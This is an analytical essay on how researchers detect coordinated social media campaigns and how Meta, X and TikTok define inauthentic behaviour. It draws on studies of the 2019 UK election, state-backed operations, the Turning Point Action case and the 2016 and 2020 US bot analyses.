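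For each day, the researchers built networks of who had retweeted whom, who had posted the same text and so on, and trained a classifier to recognise the networks that came from campaigns. When the classifier had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.98. On new campaigns and communities, F1 fell to 0.71, mainly because of more false positives. For example, a detector with 60% precision and 87% recall would score 0.71.

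Vargas and colleagues call the lower result promising but say the method needs more work before anyone uses it at scale. Their experiments had three to nine ordinary communities for every campaign. A real platform has far more, so precision there would be much lower. They also found that campaigns changed tactics over time and differed greatly from each other, which helps explain why a classifier trained on some of them struggled with the rest.

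### Coordination by degrees

If congressional offices and troll farms both coordinate, it may be more useful to ask how strongly a group coordinates than whether it does. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, using 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote. They selected the 10,782 users who retweeted most, who made up 1% of the users but had posted 39% of the tweets.

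They linked these users by how similar their retweets were, giving more weight to tweets that few people shared. They then removed the links that were unremarkable for the accounts involved, rather than all links below a fixed strength. Next they looked for communities in the network, deleted the weakest links, and repeated both steps until nothing remained. A community with a coordination value of 0.9 holds together even when only the strongest 10% of links are left.

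Seven communities appeared.

| Community | Pattern of coordination |
|---|---|
| Conservative supporters | Many weakly coordinated users and a smaller, strongly coordinated core |
| Labour supporters | Many weakly coordinated users and a smaller, strongly coordinated core |
| Supporters of tactical voting against the Conservatives | Mild, with a few strongly coordinated users scattered about |
| Scottish National Party supporters | Mild, with a few strongly coordinated users scattered about |
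| Campaigners for women affected by a rise in the state pension age | Almost entirely strong |
| Users attacking Labour, particularly over antisemitism | Almost entirely strong |
| Protesters against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay | Almost entirely strong |

The loan charge protesters were the most tightly coordinated, with a value of about 0.9. A single strict cut-off would have hidden nearly all of the coordination. When Nizzoli and colleagues kept only links with a similarity above 0.9, a threshold from earlier work, six links remained. Lowering the cut-off made the Conservative group grow much faster than the Labour one or the pension campaign, so a researcher's choice of threshold could make one party look more coordinated than another.

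High coordination was not associated with automation. Botometer scores were about the same at every level of coordination and in every community, except that the loan charge protesters scored somewhat higher. Twitter had suspended more accounts in the two groups on the Conservative side. Among the pension campaigners, the share of suspended accounts fell as coordination rose, which the researchers say may indicate an authentic grassroots movement. Suspension is a rough test of authenticity, because Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons and missed many fake ones.

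Some of the pattern may arise because the method gives extra weight to rarely shared tweets. Few people in a conversation about a general election retweet posts about a little-known tax dispute, so a small group devoted to it would look tightly coordinated even if its members had planned nothing. Nizzoli and colleagues accept that their method cannot tell authentic coordination from inauthentic.

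### Did thirteen states work together?

Researchers dispute whether states cooperate with one another, and their conclusions can depend heavily on what they compare the accounts with. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state operations, with about 120 million tweets. They counted every time one state's accounts retweeted, replied to, mentioned or quoted another's, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. Their counts for each state add up to 36,139 interactions, about one for every 3,300 tweets.

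They gave several reasons for thinking that the interactions were deliberate. Activity between states began about two years later, on average, than activity within them, and in ten of the thirteen cases it followed a substantially different pattern over time. In seven of the eleven states with enough data, posts that interacted with another state's accounts averaged more likes than posts that stayed within the operation, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The averages were small, though, with Venezuelan posts getting 0.04 likes when they stayed within the operation and 0.40 when they interacted with another state's accounts.

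They also described two partnerships in detail. The first linked 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts through 6,469 interactions. Many of these accounts belonged to "teams", such as TeamGoal and GhostBand, which had their own emojis and hashtags. Team members constantly promoted one another. A separate cluster of Cuban accounts spread false news from a Venezuelan source. The second partnership linked 329 Iranian accounts to 54 Russian ones, most of which belonged to the Internet Research Agency. Almost 97% of the activity was Iranian accounts retweeting Russian ones.

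The claim of intent rests on Wang and colleagues' explicit assumption that every interaction between two accounts in the archive is coordinated. Under that assumption, the study would have found coordination if any of the accounts had interacted. The researchers say that future work should compare these patterns with the ordinary ways organisations seek attention online.

Both partnerships have more ordinary explanations. Some accounts used hashtags that mean "follow me and I'll follow you", and people who want followers join such circles without any government's help. In the Russian case, a central account described itself as the unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans, the same disguise that @TEN_GOP used. Iranian operators pretending to be Americans may also have been fooled by it. Wang and colleagues also noted that Cuban, Venezuelan and Honduran accounts retweeted Iranian state media's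 Spanish-language channel so often that Iran may have been involved only passively.

Pantè and colleagues rechecked the claim against the control accounts that Seckin and colleagues had collected. They gave each account a score for its interest in another state:

score = (s / S) × (s / P)

Here s is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to that state's accounts, S is the total number of its retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts by that state's accounts. If an account makes ten retweets, five of them of an operation that has written 50 posts, its score is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An account that makes 1,000 retweets, five of them of an operation with 5,000 posts, scores 0.000005. Both have a raw count of five, but only the first looks like someone with a special interest in the operation.

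They then used the Mann–Whitney test, which is closely related to the AUC, to check whether a random campaign account outscores a random control account more often than chance would allow. They ran it on retweets and replies, and on the similarity between accounts from different states. They measured similarity by shared retweets, links and hashtags, by retweets within ten seconds of a post, and by similar wording. None of the 197 tests was significant. Among the pairs of states they considered potentially coordinated, the smallest p-value was 0.39, for shared retweets between Armenian and Russian accounts.

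Wang and colleagues had shown that accounts run for different states interacted with one another. Pantè and colleagues compared them with a baseline of people arguing about Venezuela or Qatar, and found no sign that the state accounts interacted more.

Even so, the second study does not show that the states acted separately. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that control data existed for only some operations, and that choosing controls by hashtag can capture conversations that are too broad or too narrow. Their data lacked six of the thirteen states (Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda), whose accounts had started 43% of the interactions that Wang and colleagues counted. For China they had 890 campaign accounts, compared with 31,119 in the earlier study. A test that compares whole groups can also miss a few dozen cooperating accounts.

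The control accounts' short histories may have tilted some tests as well. If campaign and control accounts had behaved identically, about ten of the 197 tests should have been significant at the 0.05 level by chance, and none was. Many tests may have had too little data to detect an effect. But the score also depends on how much of an account's activity is on record, and the controls' records cover only single days. A control account with 45 recorded retweets that retweets a Venezuelan account once has devoted about 2% of its recorded retweets to Venezuela. A campaign account with 9,500 recorded retweets would have to retweet Venezuelan accounts 211 times to match it. This would make the controls look unusually interested in other states and could hide real cooperation. The effect on the tests of similarity is harder to predict.

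In one documented case, however, two states ran an operation together. Twitter attributed many of the Egyptian and Emirati accounts to an operation that was managed from both countries, promoted messages favourable to the Saudi government and targeted Qatar and Iran. Both studies therefore treated Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as a single state, so neither tested the one partnership supported by independent evidence.

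### What a control group can settle

A good control group can rule out shared topics as the explanation for similar behaviour. If strangers who used the same hashtags on the same day overlap as much as the suspected accounts, the topic is enough to explain the overlap. A control group can also rule out high activity, but only if its members post about as much as the suspects, as Schoch and colleagues' comparison users did. The collection by Seckin and colleagues is the closest thing to a standard benchmark, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) still uses it to test detection, but researchers have to match the accounts by activity themselves.

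Shared hashtags don't guarantee that two groups belong to the same community either. For each campaign, Seckin and colleagues looked at the accounts it had mentioned, replied to or reposted, and checked what share the controls had also interacted with. The median was 17%, and for one Iranian campaign it was 3%. Controls chosen by hashtag talk about the same subjects as the campaign but mostly to different people, so they are a poor guide to how much overlap a close-knit community or a shared feed would produce.

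Control groups can also contain people whom the campaign has influenced. Seckin and colleagues point out that ordinary users can be both the targets of an operation and its unwitting helpers. When a campaign succeeds, real people pick up its hashtags, links and phrases, which makes any of them in the control group look more like the campaign's own accounts. The most persuasive campaign may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from its control group.

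Comparing accounts with a control group cannot reveal intent, whichever controls are chosen. The Indian tax inspectors and the South Korean agents of 2012 would both stand out from any sample of ordinary users, because both groups were acting together. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out who the people were and whether they had hidden it. The link in the Mexican tweets led to a petition hosted by Greenpeace, whereas prosecutors in South Korea had to recover an intelligence agent's emails.

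## Inauthenticity: what has to be false for a campaign to break platform rules

The Greenpeace supporters in Mexico and the South Korean intelligence agents posted in unison, but only the agents hid who they were. Platform rules mostly depend on that difference. The companies let people campaign together but forbid groups of accounts to deceive. They disagree about which deceptions count, and they have rewritten their rules several times since 2018.

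### From a ban on one company to a rule about behaviour

In April 2018 Facebook removed accounts and Pages (public profiles for organisations and causes) run by the Internet Research Agency. Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, wrote that it did so solely because the agency controlled them, regardless of what they had posted. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, describe how this ban on one organisation grew into a general rule. Facebook first used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018.

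In a December 2018 video, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, explained the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (Gleicher, 2018). François and douek paraphrase his definition as people or Pages working together to deceive others about who they are or what they are doing. Taken literally, this would include friends planning a surprise party on Facebook.

Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, narrowed the rule and set three levels of response. Against a domestic campaign in which fake accounts were central, Facebook would remove every account, Page and group directly involved, including the real ones. If the campaign was run for a government or by a foreign actor, Facebook would also remove everything else on the platform that belonged to the people and organisations behind it. The lowest level, plain "inauthentic behavior",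 covered spam and fake engagement that did not depend mainly on fake accounts, and the penalty could be as light as a warning.

### Why the rule targets conduct

Gleicher mainly argued that most of what manipulation campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from genuine users. If fifty accounts, each claiming to belong to a different nurse, post that taxes are too high, nobody can fact-check the opinion, but Facebook can find out whether the nurses exist. If they don't, it can remove the accounts without taking a position on taxes. Jakub Kalenský, writing for the website Disinfo Portal, notes that this lets platforms dismiss the charge that they act as a "Ministry of Truth".

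Fake accounts were also an easier target in other ways. François and douek point out that publishing details of invented people raises fewer privacy concerns, and that acting against foreign interference had long attracted fewer complaints about censorship than policing domestic politics.

The approach does nothing about a real person who spreads a false claim under their own name. Platforms need separate rules on misinformation for that, and those rules do require them to judge content.

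Facebook's rule was also less neutral than the company suggested. Gleicher wrote that takedowns did not depend on who was behind a campaign, but Facebook reserved its harshest penalties for foreign and government actors. The same conduct could bring a heavier penalty if the organiser lived abroad.

Companies also differed in which campaigns they made public. Twitter's archive included only operations it could reliably link to a state, whereas Facebook also reported private and commercial ones. By the end of August 2021, according to François and douek, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. These totals depend on each company's definitions and willingness to publish, so they cannot show which platform had the most manipulation.

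### Four things that can be false

People who run a campaign can mislead others about who is speaking, as when an office worker in St. Petersburg poses as an American. They can hide that the speakers are not independent, as when 200 people post an opinion from a shared script and each present it as their own. They can exaggerate the number of supporters by running several accounts each or buying likes. And they can conceal who organised or paid for the campaign, as when an influencer praises a candidate without disclosing the payment.

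Any of these can be false while the others are true. The influencer is one real person with one account, and may sincerely like the candidate. Ten friends who pretend not to know each other deceive people about their independence, but they have no funder to hide. The Internet Research Agency deceived its audience in all four ways.

The three companies' current rules cover these deceptions unevenly.

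| What is false | Meta | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's identity | Covered | Covered if the aim is to deceive or disrupt | Covered if the aim is to mislead |
| The speakers' independence | Covered if the same people control a network of inauthentic accounts | Covered if one operator runs the accounts | Covered if accounts secretly coordinate to promote a candidate or political issue |
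| The number of supporters | No longer named, but a fake audience is covered | Covered, including paid or exchanged likes and reposts | Covered, including bought likes and followers |
| The organiser or payer | Covered if false identities hide it | Accounts must be "transparent as to their source", with no specific duty to name a sponsor | Users must disclose that they post for a foreign entity; paid political advertising is banned even if disclosed |

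Meta, Facebook's parent company, has changed its wording most. Earlier versions of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy also forbade deception about the popularity of content and about who owned or controlled a Page. For a time, a campaign counted as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if its operators "primarily" sought to manipulate public debate. The current text drops all of this and requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use "adversarial methods" to evade detection or appear authentic.

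These changes broaden the policy in one way and narrow it in another. Without the condition about public debate, a sophisticated network selling fake medicine might now qualify. But a Page that real people run while hiding its owner no longer fits any listed deception as clearly as it once did. Meta's standard for advertisers is broader and bars them from using inauthentic accounts to deceive users about "origin, popularity, or purpose".

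X's rule is mainly about inflated numbers. X's *Authenticity* (2025) lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but not use several of them to push the same hashtag or respond to the same post. It also bans paying for or swapping likes, reposts and follows, but expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" to support or oppose a cause. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the policy merged older rules on spam, impersonation and scams without changing their language. X still applies it to influence operations. DiResta reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X cited the policy when it took down a foreign network that included 200 accounts posting about American AI and energy policy.

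TikTok has the broadest rule of the three. In August 2020 it banned coordinated activity that misled people about an account's "identity, location or purpose" (TikTok, 2020). TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) added popularity to that list. The guidelines reproduced in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026) forbid accounts to coordinate "secretly to promote a candidate or political issue". Real people with one account each could break that rule by hiding that they were working together. A newer version took effect on 24 September 2026, but the automated tracking service ConductAtlas reports substantive changes only to the section on regulated goods.

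To identify covert influence operations, TikTok's investigators look for evidence that accounts are coordinating, for example by using the same devices, and that they are misleading users or TikTok's systems, perhaps about their location (Pegum, *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, 2024). They also look for an attempt to "manipulate or corrupt public debate", a phrase Facebook used in its May 2021 definition of influence operations, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

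Pegum adds that the inauthentic behaviour outsiders can see on TikTok usually does not belong to a covert influence network, because such networks work harder to hide the links between their accounts. If so, methods that look for similar public posts will find a lot of spam and miss many of the more careful operations.

### Turning Point Action

In September 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, was paying teenagers in Phoenix, Arizona, to post political messages. The teenagers posted prewritten comments from their own accounts (The Week, *Facebook and Twitter suspend teen accounts*). Most were replies to news posts, and they generally cast doubt on the electoral process or played down COVID-19 (McGregor, 2020, *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*). The campaign had avoided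 enforcement because real people used their own accounts without saying whom they were posting for, according to KVIA's *Twitter and Facebook shut down accounts*.

In a later *Washington Post* article, republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro-Trump youth group* (2020), relatives of one participant said that the teenagers copied posts from a shared online document and earned bonuses when their activity drew more engagement. Participants altered the wording slightly to avoid automated detection. Some ran fake accounts alongside their own.

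Turning Point Action rejected the comparison with a troll farm. Its field director, Austin Smith, described "sincere political activism conducted by real people" who believed what they posted. The teenagers' opinions may well have been genuine, but someone reading the replies under a news article had no way of knowing that they came from one document or that the people posting them were paid. The extra accounts also made the group look larger than it was.

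Twitter immediately suspended 20 accounts for "platform manipulation and spam". It removed several hundred in September and another 262 on 8 October. Facebook removed some accounts in September and kept investigating. On 8 October it announced that it had removed 200 accounts, 55 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts, and had permanently banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the campaign. The firm's president also lost his personal account.

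Facebook's findings focused on the fake accounts, some of which had posed as left-leaning users in 2018. When the network became active again in June 2020, much of the activity came from what the company called "thinly veiled personas", duplicate accounts under slight variations of the operators' real names. Gleicher said that operators had to work harder to avoid detection because Facebook had become better at catching fake accounts.

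Twitter and Facebook responded differently largely because of their rules. A real person can send spam, so Twitter could act on the repeated messages alone. Facebook could call the campaign coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if fake accounts were central to it. If the teenagers had each used one genuine account, the campaign would probably have fallen outside Facebook's definition, even though readers would have known no more about who was paying for the comments.

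Neither company penalised Turning Point USA. Facebook said it could not determine how much the group's leaders knew about the fake accounts. Philip Howard, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned that others would try the same thing if exposure had no consequences. Gleicher replied that the company had to rely on "evidence we can observe on the platform" and called on regulators to define where advocacy ends and deception begins. A platform can detect that two accounts belong to one teenager, but it normally has no record of what a client told a contractor to do.

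The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the network and judged most of its content to be fairly standard political advocacy. The fake accounts and secret coordination set the campaign apart. This supports Gleicher's case for a conduct rule, since a moderator reading the posts one by one would have found little to mark them as part of a covert campaign.

### douek's objection

The legal scholar evelyn douek had criticised Facebook's concept two months earlier in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Coordination and authenticity, douek argued, are "matters of degree", and few posts are entirely free of attempts to game the algorithms. The companies themselves therefore decide how much coordination or pretence is too much, and they hold nearly all the evidence. Outsiders cannot check whether they treat similar cases alike, which leaves room for political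 considerations to influence enforcement.

One of douek's examples was a prank on a Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in June 2020. TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music inflated the expected attendance by reserving tickets they did not intend to use. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and shared advice on getting phone numbers so they could register with false details. Many people found this funny. douek asked how they would have reacted if believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally, or if young Russians had signed up for protests against lockdowns. Facebook replied that the prank did not meet its definition, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead users of the platform itself.

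The second example was a network of 14 large Facebook Pages that claimed to be independent. They published the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, at the same time and with the same text. Facebook again said the accounts were not fake, but months after the original report it acknowledged that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The *New York Times* had reported that the company was reluctant to act because it feared looking biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputed.

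The two decisions are poor evidence of favouritism, because Facebook applied the same test in both cases, and the Tulsa prank hurt Trump while the Daily Wire Pages served a conservative publisher. They are better evidence that the test leaves out some kinds of deception. If the Pages were really working together, they misled readers about their independence, but that didn't count because the test required fake accounts. This requirement also favours campaigns that already have many real supporters or established Pages, because they have less need to invent them.

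Facebook's rule against plain inauthentic behaviour might have covered the Pages, because it prohibited misleading people about the source or origin of content. But Gleicher wrote that the company enforced this lower-tier rule only under protocols it had approved internally, so outsiders could not predict when it would apply.

Platforms say in their defence that they judge behaviour, not political views. They also argue that publishing precise standards would teach manipulators how to stay just inside them. douek accepts that this may be true, but thinks the companies have given up too much transparency to prevent it. Facebook took a step towards openness in October 2020, when its *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) published cases from the "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive conduct. The company promised more reports, but François and douek found a year later that none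 had followed.

Many cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. The Internet Research Agency would break the rules under any threshold a company chose. The objection matters most for domestic campaigns that combine real supporters with some concealment, such as the one in Phoenix, and these are also the cases where accusations of bias could hurt a company most.

### When nothing has to be false

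In September 2021 Facebook extended the methods it had developed against coordinated inauthentic behaviour to similar campaigns run by real people without impersonation, according to Robertson's *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* in The Verge. Engler, Gurevich and colleagues had developed a framework for "coordinated authentic behavior" at Harvard in spring 2020, before real users built Stop the Steal, the movement that disputed the result of that year's American presidential election.

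Facebook called the new category "coordinated social harm". It covers groups of mostly genuine users who work together to break the platform's other rules repeatedly. Facebook first used the rule against a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement that protested against COVID-19 restrictions. Facebook could already remove a user who posted incitement, but the new rule also let it act against the network around that user, even if everyone in it was using their real name.

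The objection is that this can affect lawful protest. Suppose 5,000 people use a Facebook group to arrange a legal march, and 40 of them repeatedly post threats. If Facebook removes the whole group instead of the 40 who broke the rules, the other 4,960 lose the place where they were planning the march. Facebook has to decide how much misconduct by members makes the whole network responsible, which is another question of degree.

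Facebook can reply that it did not ban all Querdenken content and that coordination alone does not trigger the rule, so a movement whose members kept to the platform's rules would not fall under it. But those rules also forbid some legal speech, including some false claims about health, so a movement could break them repeatedly without breaking the law. The rule also gives up the main advantage of the 2018 approach, because Facebook has to judge what a network's members posted to establish that the network is harmful.

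Meta's current standard on inauthentic behaviour covers only networks of inauthentic accounts, apart from one provision on the official accounts of certain governments. Meta therefore has to rely on its other rules to act against a protest network of real people.

### Hard cases

The questions about automation, coordination, deception and the organiser have different answers in each of these cases.

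| Case | Automated? | Coordinated? | Deceptive? | Hidden organiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans post a singer's hashtag at an agreed time | Usually not | Yes | Only if some run extra accounts or buy engagement | No, if fan clubs announce it openly |
| Supporters copy a message template from their party | No | Yes | Only if they present it as unprompted | No if the party published it; yes if it was secret |
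| Influencers take money from a campaign without saying so | No | Usually, through the payer | Yes, about the payment | Yes |
| Officials post a government's message under their own names | No | Often | Not about who is speaking, though the message may be false | No |
| One company's staff run sockpuppets | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, about identity and numbers | Yes |
| A news agency's feed posts every headline | Yes | No, for a single feed | No | No |

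X's rules allow fans to all post about the singer, but not to agree to like one another's posts to inflate the figures. TikTok is more lenient about "like-for-like" promises and excludes the posts from its main recommendation feed. Party supporters who each paste the template once should be safe on X, which bans "repeatedly" posting nearly identical messages. On TikTok, it depends on whether they are coordinating in secret, so a party could protect its supporters by publishing the template.

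The platforms' rules differ most on paid influencers. Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid influencers to post memes in early 2020, and douek describes platforms as scrambling to decide what to do. TikTok's current ban on paid political advertising would cover such posts even if the influencers disclosed the payment. Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour would not cover influencers who post as themselves, though its rules on branded content might. X's Authenticity policy forbids paying people for likes and reposts, but does not specifically require people to disclose payment for their own posts.

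Meta's standard on inauthentic behaviour includes a rule that applies to authentic accounts and depends on what their posts claim. If a government has imposed a lasting block on social media, its departments and embassies may not use their official accounts to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state's territory. This is an exception, because officials who post under their own names deceive nobody about who is speaking, so a rule about conduct should not cover them.

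Automated news feeds are usually harmless, but an organisation that runs many of them can come close to breaking X's rules. X bans one operator from posting identical material from several accounts, but lets an organisation's branches have separate accounts. Either rule could apply to the twelve local 7News accounts that posted the same story about ski resorts.

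## Self-organised distortion: the shift reported in 2020 and 2021

Facebook and Twitter wrote their first rules on manipulation with hidden operators and fake accounts in mind. Self-organised distortion needs neither, because real users build and spread false or misleading claims without a central organiser. In February 2021 a team at the University of Southern California (USC) argued that this had become a bigger problem than bots in American politics.

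Chang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020*, compared the US presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. They concluded that bots still inflated the volume of political talk and echoed their own side, but that extremism organised by users themselves now overshadowed the bots' activity. They also argued that manipulation, largely foreign in 2016, had become "domestic, ingrown" by 2020.

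This claim is about both automation and who was in charge, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The Internet Research Agency's employees were people working to quotas in an office, and a domestic campaign can run thousands of bots.

### The evidence from Twitter

For the election study, the team used 240 million tweets posted between 20 June and 9 September 2020, a period that included both party conventions. The tweets came from Twitter's free data stream, which returned about 1% of all tweets. The team scored 32% of the users with the 2018 version of Botometer and discarded everyone else's tweets. They labelled the top-scoring tenth of these users "bots" and the bottom tenth "humans". The bots had posted more than four million tweets and the humans more than one million. The team used campaign hashtags to classify accounts as left or right.

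More than 80% of retweets were between accounts on the same political side. Bots mostly retweeted people on the same side, and people mostly retweeted other people. Right-leaning bots were active all summer and often posted tweets built from a template, while left-leaning bots became active around particular events.

To measure distortion, the researchers looked for hashtags linked to three groups of conspiracy theories. These were QAnon, whose believers held that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers; alleged scandals with names ending in "-gate", such as Pizzagate; and false claims about COVID-19. Almost a quarter of the users who mainly endorsed right-leaning media were likely to share these theories, compared with about 2% of those who endorsed left-leaning media. About 13% of the accounts that shared conspiracy theories were likely bots, compared with 5% of those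 that never did.

The 13% figure is the best support for the claim in these data, because Botometer did not class the other 87% of accounts as bots. But paid employees posing as ordinary voters would also fall among the 87%, as would a group of accounts that puzzled a data scientist on Twitter in November 2020. Dozens of people announced, in nearly the same words, that they were leaving a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving to another city. The accounts were not automated. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* notes that this may have been a campaign to make Americans look unable to accept an election result, or just a prank.

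The other figures have similar limits. The retweet figure is evidence of polarisation, but either a spontaneous movement or a hidden campaign aimed at partisans would produce that. QAnon's slogan, #wwg1wga, drew over 600,000 tweets from 140,000 users, or about 4.3 each, compared with 3.3 each for #obamagate. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign of a dedicated community. They were probably right, but the number of accounts does not prove it, since Elmas and colleagues had found more than 108,000 accounts pushing fake trends.

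### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published numbers conflict with the method. If bots and humans are each a tenth of the scored accounts, their numbers must be equal, but Chang and colleagues report about 11 million humans, 8.5 million of them right-leaning, and about 103,000 bots. Eleven million people also cannot have written the roughly one million tweets that the researchers attribute to them. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning humans is 3.4 to 1 in these figures, but 2 to 1 in USC's *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists* (2020), the university's account of the research.

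The 13% and 5% can't come from the top-tenth rule either. With a tenth of all scored accounts counted as bots, those shares would require about five in eight accounts to have shared a conspiracy theory, and the researchers found nothing close to that on either side. They must have used another cut-off or another set of accounts for this comparison, but they do not explain which.

Accounts that shared conspiracy theories may still have included a higher proportion of bots, but the comparison's error rate is unknown. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's tests of Botometer imply that it wrongly flagged between about 2.5% and 5.6% of people, depending on the population. At the upper end of that range, false positives could explain all of the 5% flagged among accounts that never shared conspiracy theories. Part of the gap between 5% and 13% could come from enthusiasts who post so often that they look automated.

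*Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (2021) repeats the 13% figure but cites the team's earlier election paper for it, so this is not a second measurement.

For their central claim, that users organised themselves, Chang and colleagues refer readers to Ferrara's *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (2020). Ferrara wrote it in the spring of 2020, before the election tweets existed, so the reference may be a mistake. In their own chapter, Chang and colleagues do not test who started a hashtag or whether the accounts behind it were working together. They also list places where they see the same shift towards domestic manipulation, but one of their examples, foreign interference in Taiwan, is the opposite of that shift.

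### What the team concluded in October 2020

Four months earlier, most of the same researchers had reached a rather different conclusion from the same 240 million tweets. Ferrara, Chang and colleagues published *Characterizing Social Media Manipulation in the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (2020) days before the vote. In the abstract they reported coordinated efforts by Russia, China and other countries. They also saw the links between bots, partisan media and conspiracy groups as a sign of "systematic efforts to distort political narratives".

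The evidence of foreign campaigns came from Twitter's data on accounts it had recently banned. According to USC, the researchers found campaigns from Ghana and Nigeria that targeted left-leaning users over the Black Lives Matter movement. Accounts from Saudi Arabia and Turkey engaged heavily with right-leaning users, while Russia and China mostly targeted conservatives and groups on the left-wing fringe. Ferrara said the state of manipulation was "no better than it was in 2016".

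In The Conversation's *On Twitter, bots spread conspiracy theories and QAnon talking points*, a member of the team suggested that QAnon might be less popular among real people than the media reported, because bots were inflating its apparent popularity. By February the researchers had shifted their emphasis from bots to the crowd.

Between the two publications, Trump refused to accept defeat and, on 6 January 2021, an armed mob stormed the U.S. Capitol. Those events were evidence of a large domestic movement, but the team's election data end on 9 September 2020, eight weeks before the vote, so they cannot show how it grew.

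### Was 2016 scripted and foreign?

The reported shift also depends on what happened in 2016. The Internet Research Agency's campaign was foreign, but people ran it. The Russian-linked bots that Twitter found separately sent about 1% of election tweets, while Bessi and Ferrara attributed 19% of the tweets in their 2016 collection to bots of all kinds. If both figures are roughly right, most bot tweets that year had no known connection to Russia. If Botometer misclassified many people as bots, 2016 was less automated than it seemed. Either way, the contrast with 2020 is weaker.

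USC described the bots that Ferrara had found in 2016 as mostly Russian. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, had been more careful. He wrote that attribution had proved difficult in most cases, with the Russian operation of 2016 a notable exception. He also traced political bots in the United States back to 2010, when they generated artificial support for some candidates and smeared others. Russia's Internet Research Agency began targeting American audiences only in 2014.

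Even the agency's campaign relied on real Americans. From October 2016 to May 2017 its accounts amplified more than 100,000 accounts outside their network, and around the election they mostly passed on what real users had written. The main false claim of 2020 also had a domestic source. In November 2016, President-elect Trump said he had lost the popular vote only because millions of people had voted illegally.

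Some of the contrast therefore comes from which activity investigators could identify. The Senate and the Department of Justice had documented one foreign campaign in great detail, and nobody had studied the domestic distortion of 2016 as closely.

### Comparing the two elections

The two bot studies differ at almost every step.

| | 2016 (Bessi and Ferrara) | 2020 (Chang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
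| Tweets collected | 20.7 million | 240 million |
| Accounts scored | The 50,000 most active | 32% of users |
| What counted as a bot | A score above 0.5 | A score in the top tenth |
| Share of bots among scored accounts | 14% | 10%, whatever the data |

A rule that labels the highest-scoring tenth of accounts as bots cannot show whether bots became more or less common, because it labels the same share in every election. Suppose researchers score 10,000 accounts in each of two elections, with 2,000 bots in the first and 100 in the second. Even if the detector ranks every bot above every person, the rule labels 1,000 accounts as bots both times. It misses half the bots in the first election, and 900 of the accounts it labels in the second belong to people.

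The lowest score among the 2020 "bots" was 0.485, so slightly under 10% of accounts could have scored above 0.5, the threshold that Bessi and Ferrara used. The apparent decline from 14% in 2016 may not be real, because the 2016 sample contained only the most active accounts, which tend to score higher, and the detector had since changed.

The tweet counts don't help much either. In 2020 the accounts labelled as bots posted about four times as many tweets as those labelled as humans, but the tenth of accounts with the highest Botometer scores will tend to include prolific accounts, whether people or software run them.

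To show that self-organised extremism had overtaken bots, researchers would need to measure each of them in both 2016 and 2020. Chang and colleagues had no measure of self-organisation for 2016, and for 2020 they inferred it from what was left after they had counted the bots.

### Could platform removals explain the change?

Around 2016 the Internet Research Agency could build up accounts for years before anyone shut them down. By 2020 Facebook and Twitter had teams looking for foreign networks and removed many of them. The companies made no comparable effort against domestic users posting under their own names. Foreign activity could therefore shrink relative to domestic activity even if foreign governments tried just as hard.

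Account removals could also have affected the data. Botometer can only score live accounts, and Chang and colleagues dropped the tweets of every user without a score, so their analysis excluded any account that Twitter suspended before they scored it.

If removals caused the shift, Twitter users would still have seen less foreign material in 2020, but this would not mean that foreign governments had lost interest. Their campaigns could recover if the platforms stopped looking for them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many foreign accounts the companies stopped early, including those they never disclosed.

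Researchers at the American think tank RAND, meanwhile, thought that much of the manipulation in 2020 was still foreign. Their report, *Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election* (2020), describes two kinds of account in the election debate: "trolls" with fake, very partisan personas and "super-connectors" with unusually large networks. They could not attribute the effort to a particular actor, but judged it likely foreign because it served Russia's interests and matched Russian tactics.

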